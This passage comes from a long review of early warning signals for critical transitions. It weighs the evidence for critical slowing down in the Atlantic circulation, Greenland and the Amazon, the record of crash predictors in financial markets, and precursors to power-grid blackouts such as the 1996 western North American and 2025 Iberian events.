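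Ben-Yami and colleagues then generated thousands of versions of the temperature record that were consistent with its known measurement errors. The fall in r was significant at the 5 per cent level in 86 per cent of the versions with gaps and in 65 per cent of those with the gaps filled. They conclude that the signal holds despite these errors, which seems fair, although the fall was not significant in about a third of the gap-filled versions. The variance had no overall trend, but it fell until the 1950s, probably because averaging over a growing number of observations reduced the noise.

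The 2023 study also found that Boers had overestimated the significance of the trends by generating surrogates from the recovery rates instead of the original temperatures. In the salinity data, gap filling can create false slowing, but the effect was too small to explain the trends in parts of the North Atlantic.

Correcting for changes in the shocks does not remove every artefact. Rietkerk and colleagues averaged a growing number of series of pure noise, just as an ocean average might draw on more ships over time. The autocorrelation rose significantly and the corrected recovery rate fell. The 150-year record is also short for this method. Ben-Yami and colleagues used 60-year windows, only two and a half of which fit into the record without overlapping.

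The choice of index is a more serious problem. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points out that in several models the volume of water transported by the circulation shows no warning signs before a collapse. Even a perfect proxy for the circulation's strength could therefore be the wrong thing to monitor. Researchers also disagree about whether the circulation has weakened. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) and *A Regime Shift in Atlantic Surface Currents Reveals a Step-like Decline* (2026) reach opposite conclusions.

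Finally, slowing in the Atlantic circulation would not necessarily mean that a fold is approaching. Boers found that r fell as the circulation's estimated sensitivity to warming rose, and took this as strong evidence for an approaching bifurcation, but the same relation holds when a system declines smoothly. In a simple model of the circulation, Rietkerk and colleagues found that all three indicators, including the corrected recovery rate, gave significant warnings before both a collapse and a reversible weakening.

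### Looking for the same signal in climate models

Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues (2024), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, applied the method to 133 simulations of the period since 1850 from 27 climate models. For each run, they analysed the strength of the circulation at two latitudes and the subpolar gyre index, giving 399 series. The recovery rate fell significantly in 36 of them, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

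The excess came from the two measures of strength. The gyre index had no more significant results than chance would produce, and no run reproduced the observed rise in all three indicators for that index. The signals were also inconsistent. Only four runs had a significant fall in r at both latitudes, and no model had a conclusive signal in all its runs. According to the 2024 preprint, the study could neither confirm nor deny that slowing down can be used to detect an approaching collapse, because nobody knew whether the circulation in these models was approaching one.

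The conclusion has since become stronger. Ben Yami, Blaschke and colleagues (2026) told a conference that the simulated circulation is not losing stability, and that the observed signal probably reflects a change in the real circulation. They argue that the models include the other physical processes that might affect the gyre's temperature, and that none of those processes produced the signal. This assumes that at least some models represent those processes well, as Ben-Yami and colleagues state on the accompanying poster.

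That assumption is open to doubt. The observed gyre index has fallen by about 0.5 °C per century, but in many simulations the circulation strengthened over the historical period, partly because the models probably overestimate the cooling from air pollution. Simulated data also have no gaps or changes of instrument, so the comparison tests for false alarms with physical causes but not for those that come from the observations.

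The models might also be too stable. Boers had found a similar mismatch in an older generation of models and raised concerns about whether they could predict a collapse. If the models are too stable, we would expect no slowing in the simulations even if the real Atlantic circulation were close to collapse, so its absence is weak evidence either way.

### Fresh water at the southern boundary

An alternative is to measure the feedback that is supposed to cause the collapse. The usual indicator is the fresh water that the overturning circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, at about 34° south. In a simplified version, a volume of water Q enters near the surface with salinity S₁ and leaves at depth with salinity S₂. Relative to a reference salinity S₀, the transport of fresh water into the Atlantic is

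F = Q·(S₂ − S₁)/S₀

If the incoming water is fresher than the outgoing water, F is positive and the circulation imports fresh water. A weaker circulation then imports less, so the Atlantic gets saltier and sinking in the north recovers. If the incoming water is saltier, F is negative and the circulation exports fresh water. A weaker circulation then exports less, so the Atlantic gets fresher and the circulation weakens further.

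If Q is 17.5 million cubic metres per second, the incoming water is saltier by 0.2 and S₀ is 35, F is −0.1 million cubic metres per second. If the flow then weakens by 10 per cent and the salinities stay the same, an extra 10,000 cubic metres of fresh water remain in the Atlantic every second.

*Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) describes both the sign of F and its minimum as indicators of stability. The simplified formula suggests why the minimum could matter. A growing salinity difference makes F more negative, but F must return to zero if the flow stops, so at some point the effect of the weakening flow starts to outweigh that of the salinity difference. According to *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise*, simulations by van Westen and colleagues indicate that this transport is a precursor of collapse,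 but the time between the precursor and the tipping point needs more research.

This indicator is more clearly connected to the mechanism than variance, and it requires no assumptions about the shocks. It may also explain why models and observations disagree, since Boers notes that most models probably underestimate the Atlantic's export of fresh water, which would suppress the destabilising feedback. But the indicator measures only that feedback, and Lohmann lists several processes that could counteract it, including meltwater from Antarctica, warming of the Indian Ocean, and slower melting in Greenland once the circulation weakens.

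### Greenland and the Amazon

Boers and Rypdal (2021) studied the Jakobshavn basin in western Greenland. The main feedback of interest is that melting lowers the surface of the ice into warmer air, which causes more melting. They reconstructed the height of the ice from about 150 years of melt rates, which researchers had inferred from ice cores, according to the American Physical Society. They then fitted a simple model to the reconstructed height. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the model predicts for an approaching threshold. Boers and colleagues have since found that the corrected recovery rate also falls.

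The difficulty is that the record could be shorter than a single recovery time, because Boers and colleagues put the ice sheet's typical response times at centuries to millennia. They accept that it is uncertain which feedback produced the slowing, especially since the height feedback is so slow. The signal may come from a faster feedback, such as dark ice absorbing more sunlight after the snow on top has melted. In that case, it would still matter for the basin, but it would be much weaker evidence that the whole ice sheet is near a threshold.

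Trees in the Amazon return much of their rain to the air, so losing forest reduces rainfall and could cause more loss. Boulton, Lenton and Boers (2022) used satellite measurements of vegetation optical depth, which reflects how strongly plants absorb microwaves, and found that autocorrelation had increased across much of the forest since the early 2000s. It increased faster in drier regions and closer to human activity, as expected if drought and clearing were weakening the forest.

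The strongest objection was that the record combined data from several satellites. If a new instrument is less noisy than the old one, successive measurements resemble each other more, even if the forest has not changed. For example, if the forest's true autocorrelation is 0.5, the measured value rises from 0.25 to 0.40 when instrument noise falls from half of the total variance to a fifth.

Later work has partly answered this. According to Boers and colleagues, a comparison of four single-sensor records confirmed the loss of resilience, as did separate optical measurements. They also report that, in satellite data from around the world, autocorrelation and variance are related to how fast vegetation recovers from large disturbances, as the theory predicts. This kind of check, which has been missing for lakes, makes the Amazon result the most convincing of the three as a measurement of resilience.

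The evidence from the Amazon is less convincing as a warning of collapse. *Estimating the resilience of non-stationary systems* notes that estimates of changes in vegetation resilience vary widely between methods and datasets. *Predicting instabilities in transient landforms and interconnected ecosystems* finds a loss of stability that is strongest in the heavily deforested south, while spatial indicators show no clear trend. In climate models, some simulated Amazon forests die back abruptly, others gradually, and others in patches.

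### The 2025 review and the work that followed

Boers and colleagues conclude that the Atlantic circulation, the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon and the South American monsoon have all lost stability in recent decades. They consider this consistent with approaching critical transitions, which could occur within the range of warming expected if emissions continue unchecked. But they say the records are generally too short and uncertain to determine how much warming would trigger a transition. They also reject predictions of a date for an Atlantic collapse, as does *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2023).

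The review defends the indicators against the base-rate problem by arguing that researchers should use them only where there are independent reasons to expect a tipping point. This reduces false alarms, but good reasons to believe that a tipping point exists do not show that it is close.

The four matching signals are also weaker evidence than they would be if the systems were independent. The review's simulations show that a system losing stability can pass its slow fluctuations to another system, whose indicators then rise even though it has no tipping point. Atlantic temperatures influence rainfall in the Amazon, so some of the Amazon signal could have come from the ocean.

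Work from 2026 has mostly added reasons for caution, particularly about the speed of climate change. Lohmann simulated the fold equation 10,000 times, with m falling from 1 to −1 in 15 time units and passing the tipping point halfway through. Variance and autocorrelation across the runs rose steeply just before the collapse, but m had passed the tipping point some time earlier. In single runs analysed with a sliding window, the increase was much smaller, and removing the trend within each window reduced it further.

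A late warning might still be useful, since a system that lingers after passing its threshold could return if the forcing is reversed quickly enough. Fast forcing can also cause false alarms. In *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026), when the risk in a simple Atlantic model came from the rate of change, standard indicators tended to classify non-tipping runs as tipping.

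Lohmann also argues that interpreting the indicators takes a detailed model, even though the method's main attraction is that it doesn't need one. Without such a model, researchers can't tell whether a confirmed loss of stability precedes a major collapse or a minor reorganisation. In simulations, for instance, the Greenland ice sheet has four alternative stable states, including some in which only the north or the south has collapsed. Lohmann would still accept the indicators as one of several lines of evidence if researchers first used realistic models to identify which variables should show the slowing.

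### Why one Atlantic cannot give an error rate

The modern Atlantic is a single case, whereas estimating a detection rate requires many transitions and estimating a false-alarm rate requires many cases without a transition. If the Atlantic circulation collapsed after the present signals, that would be one detection out of one, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 2.5 to 100 per cent. If it did not collapse, the warning might have been false, the transition might still be coming, or emissions cuts might have prevented it.

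Dividing the record into more windows or more patches of ocean does not provide independent evidence, because they all share the same history. The P values in these studies are false-alarm rates only if the real ocean would behave like the surrogate data in the absence of a tipping point.

Climate models can supply repeated trajectories, but the resulting error rates apply to the real Atlantic only as far as the models resemble it. So far, the historical simulations have mostly provided evidence about false alarms. Estimating the detection rate requires models in which warming later causes a collapse. In 2024, Ben-Yami and colleagues knew of very few such models, and of no study that had tested the gyre index in them. According to Lohmann, some current models simulate a collapse within the next two centuries as carbon dioxide rises, so researchers could begin to run that test.

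## Did warning indicators precede financial crashes?

Daily stock price records go back more than a century and include many crashes, so they offer far more cases to study than the Atlantic does. However, nobody has established that a crash is a critical transition.

### Is a crash a critical transition?

Markets share some features with systems that undergo critical transitions. Investors imitate one another, and falling prices force those who bought with borrowed money to sell, which lowers prices further. Recovery can take years. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, suggest that a central bank's interest rate could act as a control parameter. But no researcher has mapped a fold in a market as Dai and colleagues did in yeast, and a crash could equally be a noise-induced transition.

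Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, compare the two possibilities in a simple model:

du/dt = −h + 3u − u³ + noise

Here u is the level of the market and h is the control parameter, with a fold at h = 2. If h slowly rises to 2 under weak noise, the market recovers from shocks more and more slowly and then crashes. If h stays at 0 and the noise gets stronger, the market also crashes eventually, but its recovery rate stays at 6. By the weak-noise formula given earlier, raising the noise strength from 0.5 to 1 cuts the exponential factor in the average wait for a crash from about 66 million to about 90. Because stronger noise raises the variance but not the autocorrelation, a rise in variance alone would point to growing shocks rather than an approaching fold.

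Traders complicate this inference. Suppose a share price is 5 per cent below its equilibrium and closes a tenth of the gap each day. Anyone who notices can expect to gain 0.5 per cent by tomorrow, so traders buy at once and the slow recovery disappears. The price then follows something close to a random walk, in which each day's price is the previous day's plus an unpredictable shock. The autocorrelation of a random walk's level is always near 1. Subtracting a smoothed trend lowers the autocorrelation, but the resulting value depends mostly on the smoothing bandwidth.

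Trading does not remove patterns in volatility, because a trader who knows that prices are about to move a lot still does not know which way to bet. So a market with growing shocks would show rising variance and flat autocorrelation even if an underlying variable, such as investors' debt, was approaching a threshold. The absence of slowing in prices is therefore fairly weak evidence against a critical transition, and the title of the 2016 paper is too strong.

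### Tests of slowing down

Guttal and colleagues analysed the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, the S&P 500 and NASDAQ before the last three, and the German DAX and British FTSE before the last two. They ended each record at the market's peak, which for the Dow came at least a month before the crash, and used 500-day windows. Autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none in every market. Variance rose before the crashes, although the statistical support was weaker for the S&P 500 and NASDAQ than for the Dow. Fast and slow fluctuations grew by similar amounts, so there was no spectral reddening.

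They then searched 115 years of the Dow for strong upward trends in variance and spectral power (a Kendall's τ above 0.9) and found 16. Nine came before a crisis, with at least one before every crisis on their list, and the other seven were false alarms.

That record is better than chance but weaker than it first appears. Based on the reported dates, the alarm was on for about 22 of the 115 years. One of the nine successful alarms began more than three years before the 1929 crash, and another began in December 1995 and stayed on until after the crash of March 2000. Only seven of the 16 alarms began within a year of a crisis.

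The list of crises is also debatable. It includes a 1983 crisis in Israel but leaves out the Dow's fall in 1962, which researchers who study log-periodic models count as a crash. Guttal and colleagues class the nearest alarm, which ended in April 1961, as false. If the 1962 fall were added to the list, either that alarm would count as a success or the fall would count as a missed detection, depending on how long a warning remains valid.

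Diks and colleagues tested six series before four crises, using the last 200 and the last 500 trading days. To find out what chance would produce, they reshuffled the daily returns, rebuilt artificial price records from them and measured the trends again. The probabilities of an equally strong rise by chance were:

| Crisis and series | Autocorrelation, 200 days | Autocorrelation, 500 days | Standard deviation, 200 days | Standard deviation, 500 days |
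|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | 0.045 | 0.838 | 0.309 | 0.439 |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hang Seng | 0.668 | 0.251 | 0.241 | 0.222 |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | 0.900 | 0.825 | 0.062 | 0.683 |
| 2008 crisis, S&P 500 | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.948 | 0.052 |
| 2008 crisis, TED spread | 0.193 | 0.702 | 0.974 | 0.331 |
| 2008 crisis, VIX | 0.872 | 0.825 | 0.971 | 0.710 |

The TED spread measures how risky banks consider lending to one another, and the VIX measures the volatility that option prices imply. Diks and colleagues describe the 1987 result as evidence of slowing down, but it disappears in the longer sample. They also ran 36 tests, including those of a third indicator, mutual information, and chance alone should yield about two p-values below 0.05. They found two, the 1987 result and another that they rejected as spurious after tracing it to a change in the shape of the distribution.

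Their results do not confirm the rise in variance either, though they used shorter records and a different significance test. In *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?*, Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti (2016) also got mixed results around 2008 in ten European markets and the United States. Results also depend on the measure of variability. In *Volatility Patterns as Bubble/Crash Indicators*, LeCompte reports a study by Didier Sornette and others in which two thirds of 40 historical bubbles ended while volatility was low.

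### The log-periodic power law

Sornette, a physicist, has long argued that bubbles leave a more specific trace than rising variance. In *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014), a bubble is a period in which the price grows faster than exponentially, through ever quicker rounds of correction and rebound. The log-periodic power law describes this path:

ln P(t) = A + B(T − t)^β + C(T − t)^β · cos[ω ln(T − t) + φ]

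- P(t) is the price at time t, and T is the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end.
- A is the logarithm of the price that the bubble would reach at T.
- B is negative and sets the size of the overall rise.
- β lies between 0 and 1, which makes the rise steeper and steeper as T approaches.
- C sets the size of the oscillations, ω their frequency and φ their starting point.

Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, each cycle is shorter than the last by a factor of exp(2π/ω). In published fits, ω averages about 6.4, which gives a factor of 2.7, so crests might fall 365, 136, 51 and 19 days before T.

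The proposed mechanism starts with traders who copy their neighbours. As imitation strengthens, so does the chance that they all sell together. Investors will hold a riskier asset only if its price is rising fast enough to compensate them:

expected growth rate of the price = κ · h(t)

where h is the chance of a crash per unit of time and κ is the share of the price that a crash would destroy. If h grows as a power of 1/(T − t), integrating this equation gives the first two terms of the law. The oscillations come from assuming a hierarchical network of traders. A crash is never certain in this theory, and the bubble may end with prices merely levelling off.

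The theory is testable because it implies that the expected price must never fall during a bubble, since a probability cannot be negative. Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, found that the fitted curve did fall at some point in 18 of 30 published cases. Later versions of the model rule out such fits. But when two other researchers applied the model with that restriction to the Dow, it predicted a crash in only 65 (28 per cent) of the 229 windows that were followed by a crash within a year.

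### Seven parameters and a noisy price

A curve with seven adjustable parameters can match many price records, and very different settings may fit almost equally well. For the Hong Kong bubble that ended in November 1980, Brée and Joseph list three fits with typical errors of 35.0, 35.6 and 37.0 index points. These fits place the crash 52, 26 and 3 days ahead, respectively. *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (Brée, Challet and Peirano, 2010) attributes such problems to "sloppiness", a property of models whose parameters can vary widely together with little effect on the fit.

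A close fit is little evidence that the oscillations exist. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) fitted a log-periodic power law to smooth artificial curves with no oscillations, and the fit explained over 99 per cent of the variance. When they planted a real log-periodic signal, however, the method recovered the critical time to within about six steps from 400 steps away. They propose checking for at least three full cycles and several signs that the oscillations are statistically justified. This combined test raised no false alarms on their artificial controls.

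Researchers also have to decide what counts as a crash and where the bubble began. Brée and Joseph applied one rule to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008: a fall of at least 25 per cent within 60 trading days of a one-year high. They found 11 crashes, including one from 1981 that the model's proponents had omitted. The proponents had moved the start of the bubble forward for four of the eight crashes they studied, in one case by more than three years. The model's best fit had parameters in the accepted range for seven of the 11 crashes. Of the three crashes not used to set that range, only the 2007 crash had a best fit within it.

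### Forecasts registered in advance

Forecasts made before the event avoid most of these choices, and the early ones had a mixed record. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues describe a log-periodic prediction that Japanese government bonds would crash at the end of May 1995. An investment fund bought $1 million of options based on it, but the crash did not occur. A later prediction of the October 1997 fall in the S&P 500 succeeded, but the same spacing of market lows implied another about 20 days later, which did not occur. LeCompte reports in *When Stock Market Models Crash* that Sornette's public forecasts for the S&P 500 from 2002 to 2005 failed.

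In 2009 Sornette's group at ETH Zurich set up a much better test, described in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009). In the first round, they wrote forecasts for four assets and published only a digital fingerprint of each document, which would reveal any later change. They promised to report every forecast, right or wrong, and released the documents six months later.

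The forecasters counted Brazil's stock index and gold as successes. A European bond index had left its bubble before the forecast, and the result for cotton was unclear. But they had put off defining success, which matters for judging the gold forecast. Its wider window ran from October 2009 to September 2010, almost 11 months. Gold fell by 13 per cent within that window, but by September 2011 it was more than 50 per cent above its 2009 peak. The second round of the experiment had already listed gold, now priced in Swiss francs, as a bubble again in May 2010.

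The third round, by Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), covered 27 assets and gave end dates for 25. They rated 15 of the end dates as good, five as neutral and three as bad on a scale they call "somewhat subjective"; two scores are missing from the published table. At least 13 of the 15 good ratings were for assets that had a major correction within three days of the last data used, so most of the successes came from one fall across world markets in November 2010 and are not independent.

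These rounds have no comparison group. The group scanned thousands of assets each week and registered only the ones that looked most like bubbles. To show skill, it would also have needed to count how often similar assets without the pattern fell as much over the same length of time. Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010) reported significant results from a more formal out-of-sample test, but it concerned rebounds after falls. In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Anders Johansen themselves accepted that false alarms are difficult to avoid.

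### The signals approach and the credit gap

Economists usually look for vulnerability in the wider economy instead of patterns in prices. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart, in *The Twin Crises* (1999), studied 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. Their signals approach takes one indicator at a time, such as exports or the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for inflation). An indicator gives a signal in any month when it passes a threshold, for example the most extreme tenth of that country's history. For currency crises, a signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.

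They choose the threshold that minimises the noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = share of quiet months with a signal / share of pre-crisis months with a signal

This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. In the companion paper on currency crises, *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Reinhart reported these figures for two of the better indicators:

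| | Real exchange rate | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| Crises with at least one signal | 57% | 85% |
| Pre-crisis months with a signal | 25% | 17% |
| Quiet months with a signal | 5% | 7% |
| Signals that a crisis followed | 67% | 49% |
| Average lead | 17 months | 15 months |

The first row is the least informative. An indicator that signalled at random in 5 per cent of months would signal at least once in 71 per cent of 24-month windows, although real signals cluster, which lowers that figure. The contrast between 25 and 5 per cent of months is better evidence. The high share of correct signals also depends on the long window, because more than a quarter of the months in the sample fell within the two years before a crisis.

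The indicators were tested on the same crises used to set their thresholds. In 1999 Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo asked how the signals model and two others would have done if someone had used them in late 1996, just before the Asian crisis. The signals model was somewhat informative but still unreliable, and the other two gave no useful forecasts.

The best-known single indicator of banking crises is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of private debt to GDP minus that ratio's long-run trend. If debt is 170 per cent of GDP and the trend is 160, the gap is 10 percentage points. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe found in 2002, using data from 34 countries since 1960, that a gap above 4 points preceded 79 per cent of crises and gave false alarms in 18 per cent of other years. The Basel III banking rules use the gap to guide when banks should build up extra capital, starting when the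 gap reaches 2 points.

Banking crises are rare, so many of these alarms are still wrong. If 3 per cent of years come just before a crisis, those rates mean that about 12 per cent of alarms are right. That may be accurate enough to justify raising capital requirements, which does limited harm if no crisis comes. The gap is also hard to measure in real time, because the trend at the end of a record changes as new data arrive. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl showed in 2011 that these revisions were large in the United States.

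### Does machine learning do better?

Machine-learning models can combine many indicators and find thresholds that depend on one another, but there have been few banking crises to train them on. Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz (2019) found that several such models fitted past crises better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but predicted new ones less well. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues at the Bank of England (2020) reached the opposite conclusion with data from 17 countries since 1870. Their main test was cross-validation, in which a model can be trained on crises later than the one it is predicting. Regulators don't have data from the future, so the first result seems the better guide to how well these models would work for them.

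More recent work predicts outcomes for which there is more data. *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* (2025), by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, forecasts conditions in the US Treasury, foreign-exchange and money markets. Random forests, which average many decision trees, reduced forecast error by up to 27 per cent compared with simple time-series models, especially three to 12 months ahead. This is useful, but market stress is much more common than a crisis, and a lower average error does not show how many crises the models would miss.

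Jeevanige and colleagues compared several methods on 12 simulated collapses of a communication network, with every alarm set to avoid false alarms in the stable period:

| Method | Collapses detected | Average lead, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Log-periodic fit | 0 of 12 | – |
| Simple threshold | 0 of 12 | – |
| Variance and autocorrelation | 3 of 12 | 41 |
| Trained classifier | 12 of 12 | 334 |

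The classifier was trained on other collapses from the same simulator, but market regulators cannot get data on dozens of earlier crashes that share a mechanism with the next one.

### Interbank loans and order flow

Two other proposals use data not contained in prices. Tiziano Squartini, Iman van Lelyveld and Diego Garlaschelli (2013), in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, examined quarterly loans between Dutch banks from 1998 to 2008. When they controlled only for the total number of links, the network's structure appeared to change abruptly in 2008, with no warning. When they also controlled for how many links each bank had, the change appeared gradual and began in 2005.

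Three years would be a valuable lead. But this was one country and one crisis, analysed afterwards, and the choice of comparison determined whether there was a warning at all. The signal also disappeared when they reconstructed the network from each bank's totals, which is often all that regulators have. (Indicators for networks in general come later.)

VPIN, short for volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, works over hours. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume V and measures how one-sided the last n of them were:

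VPIN = Σ |volume bought − volume sold| / (n · V)

VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, divides trades into buckets of equal volume and averages the imbalance between buying and selling across them. A bucket of 1,000 contracts, 700 initiated by buyers and 300 by sellers, contributes 0.4 to the average. A high value is supposed to mean that traders with better information are taking one side, so the firms quoting prices may withdraw. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) reported that VPIN was unusually high in the hours before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

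Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). In their calculations, the measure reached its record after the crash, and it predicted volatility poorly once they accounted for trading volume. The two sides disagreed about how to decide which trades were purchases, which the data used in the original method do not record directly. Easley and colleagues rejected the criticism, but an indicator is not a dependable warning if classifying trades differently moves its peak from before the crash to after it. In any case, the fall reversed within the hour, so the flash crash was not a lasting change and does not count as a regime shift in the sense used here.

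### How early, and how often wrong?

The published error rates use different units, so they cannot rank the methods precisely.

| Method | Lead | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation of prices | None reliable | Nearly all crises tested | Not established |
| Variance of the Dow | Two months to over four years | None on the authors' list | 7 of 16 alarms |
| Log-periodic model | Days to months | 72% of pre-crash windows in one test | Not established |
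| Real exchange rate (currency crises) | 17 months on average | 43% of crises | 5% of quiet months |
| Credit gap (banking crises) | About a year or more | 21% of crises | 18% of other years |
| Dutch interbank network | About three years | One case only | Not established |
| VPIN | Hours, disputed | One main case | Disputed |

The credit gap and the real exchange rate have the best-documented records as warning indicators, and neither depends on critical slowing down. Both measure the build-up of a known weakness, but they leave the timing of the crisis uncertain by a year or more. The log-periodic model is the only method here that predicts a specific date, and its registered forecasts do not show that the dates were better than chance.

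## Do power grids and controlled machines slow down before they fail?

Engineers understand why power grids become unstable much better than economists understand why markets crash. Engineers can write down a grid's equations, calculate its stability limit and record its behaviour many times a second. Grids and machines should therefore be among the easier places outside a laboratory to find critical slowing down.

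### A generator near its limit

Generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step. Each one delivers power by running at a slight angle δ ahead of the grid it feeds, and the power is P_max · sin δ, which peaks at 90 degrees. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating Dynamic Instability Risk by Measuring Critical Slowing Down*, study one generator connected to a much larger grid:

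M·δ″ + b·δ′ = P_m − P_max · sin δ

Here P_m is the mechanical power driving the generator, M is its inertia and b is its damping. When P_m is below P_max, the generator has a stable equilibrium at an angle below 90 degrees and an unstable one above it. When P_m reaches P_max, the two equilibria meet at 90 degrees in a fold.

The force pulling the generator back to its stable angle is proportional to cos δ, so it weakens as the load rises. If random load changes of constant strength push on the generator, the linear formulas with the settings of Hines and colleagues give:

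| Load, as a share of the limit | Time per swing | Variance of the angle, relative to the first row | Autocorrelation of the angle, 1 second apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7 s | 1 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 5.1 s | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 7.3 s | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| 99% | 14 s | 7.1 | 0.89 |

As the load rises, a disturbed generator's swings take longer and go further but, unusually, they die away at the same rate until the load exceeds 99.9 per cent of the limit. The generator's frequency deviation is the rate at which its angle changes, and its variance is the same in every row, so an operator who watched only the variance of frequency would see no warning. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen described the same problem for a weight on a spring.

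Grids can also fail through a Hopf bifurcation, in which oscillations stop dying away and start to grow. Engineers track this with the damping ratio ζ. A lightly damped oscillation of frequency f has a recovery rate of about 2πfζ, which reaches zero at the bifurcation.

### The western blackout of 1996

On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into five parts and 7.5 million customers lost power. The official investigation published about ten minutes of frequency measurements as printed charts, which Hines and colleagues scanned and converted to numbers. Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions from Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, then computed the indicators in two-minute sliding windows and measured Kendall's τ for each of the last four minutes:

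| Minutes before the grid separated | τ, autocorrelation | τ, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

All eight trends were significant at P < 0.0001 by the paper's test. But two-minute windows that end within a minute of each other share at least half their data, so the P values are much too small.

The grid was slowing down, but in sudden steps rather than gradually. Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) report in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* that the damping of a 0.25 Hz oscillation between north and south fell from about 8 per cent to under 4 and then to 2 as two major lines tripped, the first after sagging into a tree. By the formula above, the recovery time grew from 8 to 32 seconds. After a sudden step like this, an indicator rises steadily until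 the sliding window contains only data from after the step, so the change can look like a gradual approach to a threshold.

Later, the oscillations on the lines between Oregon and California grew from 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about 70 seconds. By then the grid was already failing, so the rising variance came too late to serve as a warning.

A single step can also make a grid unstable. In a model that reproduces the 1996 event, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues disconnected the three Oregon–California lines one at a time. Losing either of two lines cut the damping from 4.8 to about 2 per cent, but losing the third cut it to −4.1 per cent, and negative damping makes oscillations grow. Indicators computed before the third line was disconnected would have no approaching threshold to detect.

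Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues say that a formula they fitted to a simulated grid would have predicted the 1996 blackout three minutes ahead. They did not analyse any ordinary days, so its false alarm rate is unknown. They acknowledge that operators would first have to observe the indicators under normal conditions. Real records of this kind are so scarce that *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 1996 record as a test case.

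### Which measurements to watch

Simulations can show which variables and locations would give a warning. Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues solved the equations of three small grids in *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013). Signs of slowing appeared consistently near the bifurcation, but autocorrelation rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables. A more dependable sign was the variance of voltage at load buses, the junctions where customers draw power, which rose substantially as the load increased. *Investigating early warning signs of oscillatory instability in simulated phasor measurements* (2013) also found that the variance of bus voltage was a good early sign of a Hopf bifurcation.

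The choice of variable to monitor matters less near collapse. *Critical slowing-down as indicator of approach to the loss of stability* (2013) shows that a single mode, or pattern of movement across the grid, dominates the fluctuations at that point. Further from collapse, stable modes can hide the one that is weakening. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) therefore uses participation factors, which measure how strongly each component takes part in a mode, to choose which buses and generators to watch in a 2,383-bus grid. This is sensible, but it requires a detailed model of the grid, which generic indicators were meant to work without.

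The simulations that gave warnings also used unusual conditions. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues used 100 simulated collapses of a nine-bus grid to calibrate a formula for the time left before failure, and the formula predicted the timing of 20 others fairly well. But demand in these runs grew by 21 to 27 per cent a minute, and every run ended in a collapse.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in what ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the first event of its kind in Europe. ENTSO-E is the association of European transmission operators, and its expert panel led the official investigation. The panel found that excess voltage had made generators disconnect one after another. Several measurements changed beforehand:

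| Local time in Spain | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about 09:00 | Voltage became more variable |
| From about 10:30 | First significant voltage variations |
| 12:03–12:07 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz |
| 12:19–12:21 | Oscillation at 0.2 Hz |
| 12:32:57 | First major loss of generation, 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16–12:33:17 | Loss of a further 1,655 megawatts |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

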